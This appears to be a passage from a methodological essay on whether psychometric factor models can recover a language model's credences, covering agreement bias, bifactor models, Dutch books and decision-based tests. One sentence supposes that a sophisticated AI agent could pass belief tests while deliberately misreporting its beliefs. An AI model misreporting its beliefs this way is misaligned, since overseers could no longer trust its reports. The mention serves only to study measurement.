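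"Agreement bias" is a loose name for this bias, since some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. Negation doesn't seem to explain it, because dropping the reversed items that contain a negation barely changed the correlations. The ten proprietary models also showed the bias, but less than the 46 open ones.

Meyer and colleagues also show that the effect of such a bias on reliability depends on the share of reversed items. They examined 29 personality and risk instruments, including some choice tasks. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the items hardly correlated, and alpha fell to zero or below. In the models, the share of reversed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 in people.

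Each row in this study is a model with a single b. In a table of one model's credences, that b would be an intercept, so the 81 to 90% figure does not measure how large a second factor would be among that model's answers.

A study with many rows per model found a very different pattern. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a workplace survey as each of 100 real Lithuanian employees, using a short profile of the person's job and background. In all 31 models they checked, forward and reversed items correlated negatively before any rescoring, as they should. The models' tendency to agree averaged only 0.24 standard deviations above the employees'. A model that agrees slightly too much in every role adds nothing to the variance between roles. The pattern may also differ because the profiles gave the simulated employees something to differ about,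 and because each model answered the whole survey in one response.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for agreement bias in one-word answers. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, judged passages of legal text. A neutral wording offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other wordings asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether it disagreed. On the 3,394 English questions, the models answered "no" to the plain yes-or-no wording 31 to 203% more often than they chose the second option under the neutral wording. For GPT-4o, the count rose from 1,265 to 2,145. Braun concludes that in English the models lean toward "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

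The counts don't fully support that direction. Answering no under the "disagree" wording amounts to choosing the first option, but those noes are still compared with neutral choices of the second. GPT-4o gave 1,476 noes there, which is more than its 1,265 neutral choices of the second option but far fewer than its 2,129 of the first. The total number of yeses across both forms is a better test. An unbiased model would answer yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", for a total of 3,394. GPT-4o gave 3,335 yeses, while the other four models gave a surplus, with totals between 4,076 and 4,414. The extra noes under the plain wording might instead come from a preference for whichever option the neutral wording listed first.

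These studies all used questionnaires or survey-style questions, and none elicited credences. The algebra and the risk of an inflated alpha apply to credences too, but the size and direction of the bias may not be the same. The bias may be small for stated probabilities, since the probabilities that Potash's models gave to X and not-X typically summed to almost exactly 1. The sums for a minority of propositions could still be far from 1.

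### Crossing what is asked with how it is asked

Answer formats, like yes-saying, can create factors. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the standard design for finding these factors. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* recounts that they regarded every test as combining "a particular trait content" with a measurement procedure. In their *multitrait-multimethod* design, the researcher measures several traits by each of several methods and compares the correlations.

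When each row of the data is a proposition, a "trait" is any quantity that varies between propositions. A researcher might measure two traits, the probability that a statement is true and the probability that a randomly chosen adult would agree with it, asking for each as a percentage and as fair betting odds. Suppose every answer loads .8 on its trait and .4 on a factor for its format, the two traits correlate at .5, and the format factors are uncorrelated with each other.

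| Pair of answers | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth as a percentage, truth as odds | .8 × .8 | .64 |
| Truth as a percentage, agreement as a percentage | .8 × .8 × .5 + .4 × .4 | .48 |
| Truth as a percentage, agreement as odds | .8 × .8 × .5 | .32 |

The first correlation is evidence of *convergent validity*, meaning that different methods agree about one trait. *Discriminant validity* requires that different traits remain distinguishable even when measured by the same method. Here the shared percentage format raises the correlation between truth and popularity from .32 to .48. Using only percentages would therefore overstate by half how closely the model's credences follow popular opinion.

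*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found no convergence between two answer formats. Ratings of statements such as "I tend to..." and choices between responses to a scenario were meant to measure the same twelve tendencies, but they ordered the 25 models in unrelated ways, with a mean correlation of −.067. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* reports the opposite result for three language models that rated 1,626 occupations on six kinds of vocational interest. When the models were treated as the methods, ratings of the same interest by different models correlated at .949 on average. Ratings of different interests averaged −.057 within a model and −.060 between models, so coming from the same model did not noticeably raise the correlation. But the study varied only the model and gave all three the same prompt,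 so it could not distinguish agreement from a distortion due to that prompt.

The usual statistical model for such data is

answer = intercept + trait loading × trait + method loading × method factor + error

In the *correlated-trait correlated-method* version, traits may correlate with one another and method factors may correlate with one another, but traits are uncorrelated with method factors. For example, two method factors correlate if a language model's willingness to bet rises and falls with its willingness to give high percentages. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, notes that the term "method factor" is misleading because the factor varies over the people measured, not over the methods. For credences, it varies over propositions. Maul also criticizes the common definition of a method effect as extra variance, because this definition includes random noise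 and leaves out constant shifts, which can be a serious bias. Software often fails to find a stable solution for the correlated-trait correlated-method version, or returns an impossible one.

### A general factor and a factor for each format

A *bifactor model* is simpler. Every prompt loads on a general factor and on a factor for its own format, and all the factors are uncorrelated. For example, three percentage prompts might each load .7 on the general factor and .4 on the percentage factor. Three betting prompts, which record the log-odds of accepting a bet on the proposition, might each load .5 on the general factor and .6 on the betting factor.

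*Explained common variance* (ECV) is the general factor's share of all the variance that the factors explain. The general factor contributes 3 × .7² + 3 × .5² = 2.22 and the format factors 3 × .4² + 3 × .6² = 1.56, so

ECV = 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.56) = .59

*Omega-hierarchical* (ω_h) is the share of variance in the summed score that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of general loadings)² / variance of the sum

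The general loadings sum to 3.6, so the general factor contributes 3.6² = 12.96 to the total variance. The format factors contribute 1.2² + 1.8² = 4.68 and the errors 2.22, for a total of 19.86. ω_h is therefore 12.96/19.86 = .65. Alpha for the same six prompts is higher, at .84, because it also includes most of the variance from the format factors. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses a common rule of thumb that a scale is essentially one-dimensional if ω_h is at least .80 and ECV is at least .70. The example falls below both values, but the paper treats them as heuristics rather than decision rules.

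Passing them wouldn't settle the matter, because a large general factor can be an artifact. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the bifactor structure of the models' answers with that of 263 real employees. ECV was higher in the models on all four questionnaires, by .08 to .12 on average. On the work performance questionnaire, it was .45 in people and .58 in the models, and ω_h was .09 higher in the models. On the other three, ω_h was close to 1 in people and nearly the same in the models. Subscales that measured distinct things in people also tended to merge in the models' answers. By a common criterion, a third of subscale pairs were indistinguishable in the human data, compared with two thirds in the models' data.

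The stronger general factor didn't make the answers more useful. For each model, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression that predicted simulated employees' performance from their attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. The average R² was −.14, worse than predicting the mean for everyone, while a regression fitted to people reached .28.

They suggest two explanations but haven't tested them. A model might reduce a profile to one overall impression, such as "hardworking", and answer every question to match it. Or it might choose a point on the scale early in its response and reuse it for similar questions. Asking for each credence in a separate conversation would rule out the second explanation, but the model could still form an overall impression in each conversation, such as how respectable a claim sounds.

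### Rival solutions for the same correlations

The bifactor example has a further problem, which is that six such prompts can't determine its loadings. Any two percentage prompts correlate at .7² + .4² = .65, any two betting prompts at .5² + .6² = .61, and a percentage prompt correlates with a betting prompt at .7 × .5 = .35. These are three numbers for four unknown loadings, and other sets of loadings reproduce them exactly:

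| Solution | Percentage prompts (general, format) | Betting prompts (general, format) | ECV | ω_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .70, .40 | .50, .60 | .59 | .65 |
| No percentage factor | .81, 0 | .43, .65 | .67 | .70 |
| No betting factor | .45, .67 | .78, 0 | .64 | .68 |

ω_h barely moves, but the general factor changes its meaning. In the second solution it is whatever the percentage prompts share, in the third it is whatever the betting prompts share, and those two quantities correlate at only .56. A model with no general factor, just a percentage factor and a betting factor that correlate at .56, fits equally well too. If the prompts within a format differ in their ratio of general to format loading, the data can in principle single out one bifactor solution, but small differences leave it poorly determined.

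Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, describe several real studies in which one specific factor vanished. The general factor then takes on the meaning of the prompts or questions whose specific factor vanished. They trace part of the problem to treating fixed, distinct methods as interchangeable. Percentages and bets are distinct methods, unlike paraphrases of one percentage prompt, which are roughly interchangeable. For distinct methods, they favor choosing a reference method in advance and giving only the others a method factor. With percentages as the reference, this is the second solution in the table, chosen explicitly. In their simulations, the usual measures of fit often failed to identify the wrong model.

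Good fit is weak evidence for a bifactor model. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that, on batteries of mental tests, the bifactor model fit better in more than 90% of comparisons with a model in which the general factor acts only through narrower abilities. This may be partly because the bifactor model is more flexible. *Parsimony in Model Selection* (2020) cites a study by Bonifay and Cai in which a bifactor model tended to fit data in general better than two other models with the same number of parameters. The paper also describes an analysis of a self-esteem questionnaire in which method factors helped to explain inconsistent answers, although one factor was enough for most respondents. Similarly, if the language model misreads a few propositions, its credences in them could produce a method factor that is irrelevant to the rest.

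The loadings can also depend on assumptions the researcher has little reason to prefer. In *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, allowing the specific factors to correlate raised the average loading of symptoms such as aggression on the general factor from .34 to .52. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) found that a bifactor model fitted its questionnaire slightly better than a model with four correlated factors. It kept the four-factor model because the bifactor model did worse on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters and had one unstable specific factor.

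Adding a third format would remove the ambiguity in the example. If three rating prompts loaded .6 on the general factor, they would correlate .42 with the percentage prompts and .30 with the betting prompts. The triad formula would then give the percentage prompts a squared general loading of (.35 × .42)/.30 = .49, or a loading of .7.

Reversed bets can do the same with only two formats. Suppose the researcher also offers bets against each proposition, and the betting factor is a willingness to gamble that makes the language model readier to accept either side. With a general loading of .5 and a betting loading of .6, two bets on the same side correlate at .5² + .6² = .61, but bets on opposite sides correlate at .6² − .5² = .11. Half the difference is .25, the square of the general loading. This works only if the betting factor is a willingness to gamble. If betting prompts instead lead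 the model to weigh the evidence differently, bets for and against a proposition will move in opposite directions, and the calculation will include that difference in the general factor.

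## Whether the common factor is the model's credence

After a researcher has allowed for agreement bias and answer format, the templates may still share a general factor. To conclude that this factor is the model's credence, the researcher needs five premises:

1. One number per proposition explains how the answers to different templates vary together.
2. Something inside the model corresponds to that number and causes the answers.
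3. That thing is how probable the model takes the proposition to be, not some other property such as how familiar it sounds.
4. What distinguishes propositions from one another also produces the model's answers about each single proposition.
5. It does what credences do, which is to guide choices, change with evidence and fit together with the model's other credences.

A good fit supports only the first premise. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) counts a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations between templates can't by themselves establish either condition.

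### Other things that could make the templates agree

| What the factor might be | Why the templates would agree | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Familiar claims get high percentages and attract bets | A claim and its negation sound equally familiar but get opposite scores |
| Surface cues, such as exact figures | The same sentence appears in every template | Scores stay the same when the sentence is reworded |
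| Typical human opinion | The model imitates what people would answer in each format | Popular misconceptions get low scores |
| Commitment to an answer already given | Every template asks the model to stand by that answer | The same answer gets the same score when someone else gives it |
| The truth | Each format follows the facts by its own route | Templates agree about which falsehoods are more plausible |

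Negation is probably the easiest of these checks. A familiarity score would tend to be high for both a well-known claim and its denial, but with Potash's models, the stated probabilities for a claim and its denial typically summed to almost exactly 1.

Human opinion is harder to rule out. The model in the Baikal table gives a 3% probability that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, so it isn't repeating the popular belief. But many writers have debunked that belief, and a model that imitated well-informed writers would also answer 3%. If a model learned nearly everything from text, what it finds probable may seldom differ from what such a writer would say.

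The truth about Lake Baikal can affect a model's answers only through its training or the prompt, but the percentage and betting formats might draw on different parts of the training and agree only because both are often right. If answers in each format correlated at .7 with the truth and their errors were independent, the two sets of answers would correlate at .49 over all propositions and at zero among the false ones. A researcher can test this by repeating the factor analysis on the false propositions alone.

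### Differences between propositions and the state behind one

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) discusses the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test if he had been less intelligent. An ordinary factor analysis compares many people's test scores at one time. Each person has a single, constant position on the factor, so the data don't show what would happen if that position changed. The paper argues that the claim therefore compares Einstein with other people, and that treating it as a claim about a cause within Einstein commits the fallacy of division. This fallacy assumes that what is true of a group is true of its members. Different people's answers could even follow different factor models over time while a single model fits the group as a whole.

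In the table of credences, propositions take the place of people. Lake Baikal's factor score of 0.89 means the answers would probably have been lower if the researcher had picked a less credible proposition. It doesn't follow that the model has a state concerning Lake Baikal that would lower all four answers if it were weaker.

Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within subjects. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), crediting the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind using latent variable models.

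Borsboom and colleagues point out that height doesn't have this problem, because platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Evidence could do for a credence what the shoes do for height. Suppose the researcher adds an encyclopedia entry about Lake Baikal to the prompt, and it raises η by one unit. With the loadings of 1.35 and 0.60 from the earlier example, the percentage answer should rise from 90% to 97% and the betting answer from 50% to 65%. If only the percentage moved, the factor that distinguishes propositions would not be what produces the answers about this one. The kidney-disease cases in Smolin and Wilder's experiment differ in their evidence, but the experiment compares different patients rather than adding a fact to one patient's record.

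It is easier to test whether a measurement model holds within one language model than within one person. Borsboom and colleagues call this untestable for a person, because the test would require repeating a question many times and brainwashing the person in between. With a language model, starting a new conversation before each repetition has the same effect as the brainwashing.

The common factor is even less like a credence when the rows are models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 language models 45 psychological questionnaires and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 on this component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3. Each model has just one score, so the component can't be any model's credence in a proposition.

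The study also shows why factors should be named cautiously. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure each correlated above .9 with the component, so their titles don't reveal what it is. Further checks suggested that it partly reflects how readily a model attributes feelings and bodily sensations to itself, and partly a tendency to give socially desirable answers. But six human-rated properties of the questions explained only 22.1% of the variance in how strongly each question correlated with the component. A factor shared by prompts that all mention probability could likewise be something other than the model's credence.

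### Agreement without a common cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations Spearman attributed to a general factor could arise without one. He proposed that each mental test draws on a sample of many small, independent elements, later called bonds, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose a language model has 100 unrelated cues about each proposition, and each template uses a random selection of them. The percentage template uses 81, the frequency template 64, the falsity template 36 and the betting template 16. The percentage and frequency templates will share about 52 cues, so their correlation will be about 52/√(81 × 64) = .72. On average, the other five correlations also match those in the earlier example, and the tetrads vanish. Yet only about three cues affect all four templates. The sum of the 100 cues would satisfy the one-factor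 model, with a loading of .9 for the percentage template, even if no part of the language model added them up.

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), propose *mutualism*, in which cognitive processes benefit one another as a person develops. Positive correlations between test scores then emerge with no common cause. To take a simple linear case, suppose two processes start out unrelated and each gains 0.3 units for every unit of the other. They end up correlating at .55. Using a separate conversation for each prompt stops one answer from influencing another, but it doesn't undo the effects of training. Practice at stating probabilities might improve a model's bets, and practice at betting might improve its stated probabilities.

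A single factor can also fit the data when the language model has no *degrees* of belief. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof that a model with two types of case can produce the same means and correlations as a model with one continuous factor. If η could only be 1 or −1, with half the propositions at each value, the four templates would correlate exactly as before. The language model would accept some propositions and reject others, and its reports of this would be noisy. A researcher can test for this by checking whether the templates correlate among the accepted propositions alone. They would if credence came in degrees, but not if there were only two types.

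Changing one piece of evidence at a time would help distinguish overlapping cues from a common cause. A common cause should make every change shift the answers to the templates in proportion to their loadings, whereas with overlapping cues some changes would shift the percentages but not the bets.

### Whether decisions contain information that the belief leaves out

If a stated probability is the belief behind a model's decisions, it should contain everything relevant that the model knows about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. When asked separately for a diagnosis, the model diagnoses the disease in 20 of the 100. Of those 20 patients, 12 have the disease, as do 18 of the other 80. The diagnoses therefore contain information about who has the disease that the stated probability lacks. Formally, the decision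 and the outcome should be independent given the belief.

Yamin and colleagues tested this on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and complaints of fever and of crying in children. They used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases per task. The model could diagnose the condition as present or absent, or defer. All 16 combinations of task and model failed the test, but often by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the outcome by an average of 15% for Llama and by about 5 or 6% for the others. The average reduction was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

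Some failures would occur even if a single credence underlay all the model's answers and decisions, because a stated probability measures that credence with error. Suppose the stated probability correlates at .9 with the credence, while the decision and the outcome each correlate with it at .6 and are otherwise unrelated. After controlling for the stated probability, the decision and the outcome still correlate at about .10. A fairer test of the latent variable would control for a factor score from several templates and allow for its remaining error. If decisions still predicted outcomes, the factor would be missing information that the model uses in its decisions, as would happen if the factor measured only familiarity.

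An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would satisfy independence, so Yamin and colleagues also required that, as the stated probability of disease rises, choices shift consistently toward actions that are better if the disease is present. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition and one clearly violated it. The other six were compatible with choices that never moved in the wrong direction but sometimes failed to move.

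Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the data can't be distinguished from those of a nearly rational agent that holds the belief it states. The proof doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. They compare passing the tests to failing to refute the reported belief, and note that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its belief.

### Changing a model's confidence from inside

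*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, then asked them again with a fifth option to abstain, which the model chose 56.6% of the time. The token confidence of the model's original answers predicted these abstentions, with a standardized effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, how well retrieved documents matched it, or the meaning of its wording. This is some evidence against familiarity and surface cues as the common factor, to the extent that these rough measures capture them.

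The paper then manipulated Gemma 3 27B's internal activity directly. It subtracted the average activity in 25 low-confidence trials from the average in 25 high-confidence trials, then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed 500 other questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

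That split is less informative than it looks. For this experiment, the paper defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when this difference was negative. The manipulation controlled abstention, but it could have changed Gemma's readiness to answer rather than its credence. A more direct test of a common factor would apply the same manipulation and check whether percentages, ratings and bets all move in proportion to their loadings.

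Wording mattered here too. In a later phase, models were told to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. Gemma hardly responded to the instructions that worked for GPT-4o. But with 13 of 20 paraphrases, it abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%.

### Commitment or credence

Kumaran argues that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, because it better predicts whether the model will stand by the answer than whether the answer is correct. On a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score for predicting whether the model stands by its answer was higher by an average of .16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format.

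Kumaran points out that this gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer below some confidence threshold, its confidence will predict the decision almost perfectly, but uncertain answers will still sometimes be right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder of the ten-class ratings still ranked the model's decisions correctly a median of 64% of the time, but ranked right answers above wrong ones only 49% of the time. In Gemma 4, a classifier that read the model's activity just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining, scored .94 for the later decision and only .66 for correctness.

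These results show that stated confidence has a component that affects commitment but has little to do with accuracy. That component could still be credence, because credences can be wrong. Suppose a model overrates any answer that contains a famous name. Its stated confidence in such answers and its willingness to stand by them would both rise, but its accuracy wouldn't, which would produce the pattern Kumaran found.

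Changing the stakes would be a better way to separate credence from readiness to commit. A larger penalty for errors should make the model withhold more answers but should not change its credences. If its stated confidence also fell, that confidence would be behaving like a readiness to commit. The small Gemma and Qwen models whose stated probabilities changed when a prompt also described a decision may have this problem.

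### Bets that guarantee a loss

Credences should also obey the rules of probability. If they don't, someone could make a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the corresponding odds that yields a profit whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. This equals the smallest e for which changing each probability by at most e can make the whole set coherent.

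In one of their examples, a model gave probabilities of .4000 and .3833 to two ranges of a stock's return, and .8167 to the two ranges combined. The parts add up to .7833. Raising each part by .0111 and lowering the total by .0111 makes the parts add up to the total, so the guaranteed profit is .0111.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate session. Incoherence ranged from .002 for GPT-OSS-120B to .199 for Mistral Small 3.2, which means that the probabilities could be made coherent by changing them by an average of at most 0.2 percentage points for the first model and 20 points for the second. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of .91.

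GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging runs barely improved its coherence. Irrelevant remarks by the person asking could increase incoherence roughly tenfold. The largest increases came when the person mentioned a gut guess of 70% or expressed optimism about the stock. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed almost all the incoherence, but then the model could make its numbers consistent as it wrote them.

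The main comparison used one wording per event, so the incoherence might come from prompt-specific errors rather than from the factor. Potash's repeated wordings come closer to testing the factor, and some incoherence persisted in Gemini. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherent answers may not correspond to true beliefs, and that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

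A factor has no probability scale of its own, but the rules of probability could help provide one. If a statement and its negation have the same factor score, a coherent credence in each must be .5. If ten lottery tickets have the same score and exactly one will win, a coherent credence that any given ticket will win must be .1. With enough such cases, a researcher could fix the scale without choosing an anchor template, then check whether other propositions obey the rules on that scale. The researcher might also be able to tell whether the percentages in the Baikal table were 1.35 too high or the other answers 1.35 too low.

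### Doubts about attribution and the interpretationist reply

Keeling and Street doubt that current methods track a model's credences, even if it has any. For example, one might equate a credence with the probability of the token "Yes". But "sure" also affirms a proposition, and even after counting every such word, the analyst has no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Any such rule also arbitrarily favors one of several equivalent wordings. The answers also depend on *temperature*, a user-chosen setting that controls how random the model's output is.

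The factor model solves part of this problem. It uses many wordings and weights them by how well they agree, so no single wording has to be correct. Temperature divides the log-odds of yes against no by a constant, so doubling it turns a .90 probability of yes into .75. Doubling the temperature for one template would therefore halve that template's loading and intercept but leave the factor the same.

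Keeling and Street's doubts about whether the credences exist remain. They take researchers to be claiming that models have real mental states that help cause behavior. Classifiers can predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, but Keeling and Street point out that this activity could in principle be a desire whose strength happens to correlate with the truth, rather than a belief. A model's own reports are weak evidence too, because its training teaches it to mimic human language.

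*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use in producing the model's behavior. Dutch books test coherence, and measurement invariance across topics resembles uniformity. Yamin and colleagues describe their tests as a way to apply the use requirement. But a factor score summarizes outputs, so a researcher would have to find the corresponding state inside the model to meet the requirements fully.

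Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, would reply that this standard is too strict. They hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and goals to it reliably predicts what it does, and that nobody has to find a separate internal object for each belief. The model with 100 cues could then have a credence, because the sum of its cues predicts its answers. A strict mentalist would object that nothing in the model corresponds to that sum. For interpretationists, Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting decisions from other answers would be direct evidence for attributing credences to the best models.

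A factor can predict behavior without being a credence, though. If familiarity drove both percentages and bets, a familiarity score would predict both. Interpretationists usually require the attributed beliefs to make sense of the behavior, given the system's evidence and goals. Fitting a separate curve for each prompt doesn't guarantee this, because such curves can fit a model that screens patients at a 20% risk but accepts the equivalent bet only at 35%. Predicting responses under a new framing from the threshold in the instructions is better evidence, because it assumes that the model acts on its belief roughly as it should.

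## What several factors would mean for attributing credences

Even if one number per proposition doesn't explain the answers, the model may still have only one credence in each proposition. Suppose the prompts that ask for a report (percentages and ratings) share one factor, and the prompts that ask for a choice (bets and screening decisions) share another. The model might have two beliefs about Lake Baikal, or it might have one belief and a bias that affects its answers.

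### Counting factors and counting beliefs

Suppose each report prompt loads .8 on the report factor, each choice prompt loads .8 on the choice factor, and the two factors correlate at .6. Two report prompts then correlate at .8 × .8 = .64, and a report prompt correlates with a choice prompt at .8 × .8 × .6 = .38. The researcher can replace these factors with two new ones, the first proportional to their sum and the second to their difference. The new factors are uncorrelated because the old ones have equal variances.

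| | Report factor | Choice factor | Sum | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report prompts | .80 | 0 | .72 | .36 |
| Choice prompts | 0 | .80 | .72 | −.36 |

Both pairs of factors imply the same correlations, so more data from these prompts would never favor one pair over the other. Changing the axes in this way is called *rotation*. The first pair looks like two overlapping beliefs, while the second looks like one belief, which explains 80% of the shared variance, and a tendency for the model to report more confidence in some propositions than its bets imply.

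Researchers choose a rotation partly by convention. Smolin and Wilder's two-dimensional model uses the stated probability to define the first dimension, and using a bet instead would have given a different first axis. *Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026), which analyzes medical data, warns that its constraints don't fully fix the rotation and that its factor labels don't prove a biological mechanism. Some of its factor scores changed substantially depending on which variables could load on which factors.

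The number of factors is also partly a choice. Parallel analysis of the questionnaire that Contreras gave to 25 models found 19 factors, most of them small method factors. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and kept five.

Experiments can give a reason to prefer one set of axes. If new evidence about a proposition changes both reports and choices, while different payoffs change only the choices, then the sum behaves like a belief and the contrast doesn't. If some evidence changes only the reports and other evidence changes only the choices, it becomes more plausible that the model has two beliefs.

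### A strong general factor with small method factors

If every prompt loads .8 on a general factor and .2 on a factor for its answer format, two percentage prompts correlate at .68, and a percentage prompt correlates with a betting prompt at .64. The natural reading is that the model has one credence, which each format slightly distorts.

The distortion could still be large for a few propositions. With a loading of .2, the method factor explains only 4% of the variance in a prompt's answers, but that 4% could come from a shift of one standard deviation, up or down, in one proposition out of 25, with no shift in the others. For that proposition, the percentages and the bets might express different beliefs. A researcher should therefore check the largest method scores before attributing a single credence for every proposition.

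Some distortions also do more than add a constant. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, the cues about attitude that raised stated confidence also weakened its correlation with the models' internal probabilities. A constant shift would not have changed that correlation, so the cues must have lowered the loading, added noise or pushed answers to the top of the scale. Telling the models to make their confidence reflect those internal probabilities changed neither average stated confidence nor the correlation.

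New evidence about Lake Baikal would test the one-credence reading. If that reading is right, the evidence should change the general score but not the method scores. If the evidence changed only the betting factor, that factor would contain something belief-like, even if its loadings were small.

### Separate factors for reports and choices

If reports and choices correlate only weakly, the model's beliefs might be *fragmented*, meaning that different bodies of information guide different parts of its behavior. The idea goes back to David Lewis's *Logic for equivocators* (1982). Lewis had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) describes behavior that might go with these beliefs. Lewis uses one map of the town to point north when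 he is on the street and a different map when he is on the train. Each map is consistent, so we can explain what he does in either place without attributing to him a belief in an impossible geography.

Egan also discusses an example of Robert Stalnaker's that is closer to the case of reports and choices. A shrewd chess player gives sincere but terrible advice, sometimes while playing an excellent game. One set of beliefs about chess explains the moves and another explains the advice.

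Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this into a decision theory. They represent an agent by an *access table*, which pairs each kind of choice situation with its own coherent probability function. The agent should maximize expected utility using the function for its current situation. For example, a model's table might give an event a probability of .60 when a prompt asks for a percentage and .30 when it offers a bet. The model would then be right to refuse a bet on the event at 2:1, because .30 is below the one-third threshold for accepting. Fragmentation needn't be a malfunction. Elga and Rayo credit Egan (2008) with the suggestion that it might be a practical necessity for agents whose senses are imperfect but produce beliefs immediately.

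The boundary between fragments might not separate reports from choices. In another of Egan's examples, Lucille can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Prompts can differ in the same way. An open question requires the model to produce the answer, while a true-or-false question supplies it. If the report prompts were all true-or-false and the choice prompts all required recall, a factor analysis couldn't separate the two distinctions.

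Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that fragments only redescribe the behavior they are supposed to explain. If calling a fragment active means only that the agent is disposed to act on the beliefs in it, then the theory predicts that agents will act on a belief whenever they are disposed to act on it. If psychologists discover the actual conditions that activate a belief, Norby argues, those conditions explain the behavior and the fragments are unnecessary.

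The objection succeeds against an access table with a separate row for each of sixteen prompts, because such a table could fit any answers. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, accept that overly fine conditions would turn the table into a list of dispositions. They want conditions fine enough to capture the agent's behavior but coarse enough to describe it systematically. A factor model makes that compromise testable. If a language model has one credence for all reports and another for all choices, its answer to one bet should predict its answers to other bets about the same proposition, including newly worded ones. The conditions alone don't yield that prediction, because they specify only which prompts belong together, not how confident the model is.

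A different explanation is that the model has one credence but its goals vary. For instance, it may be more reluctant to bet on medicine than on geography. Elga and Rayo's theory allows this too, because they suggest a fuller table could pair each probability function with its own set of values.

Insurance could separate caution from a lower credence. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* builds its decision prompts, which include bets and insurance, from a single threshold. At a threshold of 25%, the model can pay 100 for insurance that pays out 400 if the event happens, or stake 100 on a bet with a net gain of 300. Now compare three agents:

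| Agent | Insurance | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Credence .30, cares only about expected value | buys | accepts |
| Credence .30, strongly risk-averse | buys | declines |
| Reports .30 but chooses as if the probability were .20 | declines | declines |

Risk aversion makes insurance more attractive and bets less attractive, while a lower credence makes both less attractive. The test works best with abstract amounts, because in a medical case a model might regard a missed disease as worse than the prompt specifies. It would then choose as if its credence were higher.

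The most capable models may show little difference between the probabilities they state and those their decisions imply. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared each stated probability with the one implied by the threshold at which the model's decisions switched. The two were closer in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, all with reasoning, than in Llama 4 or in Qwen 3.6 without reasoning. But the comparison covers only cases where decisions switched once, which leaves out the most erratic behavior.

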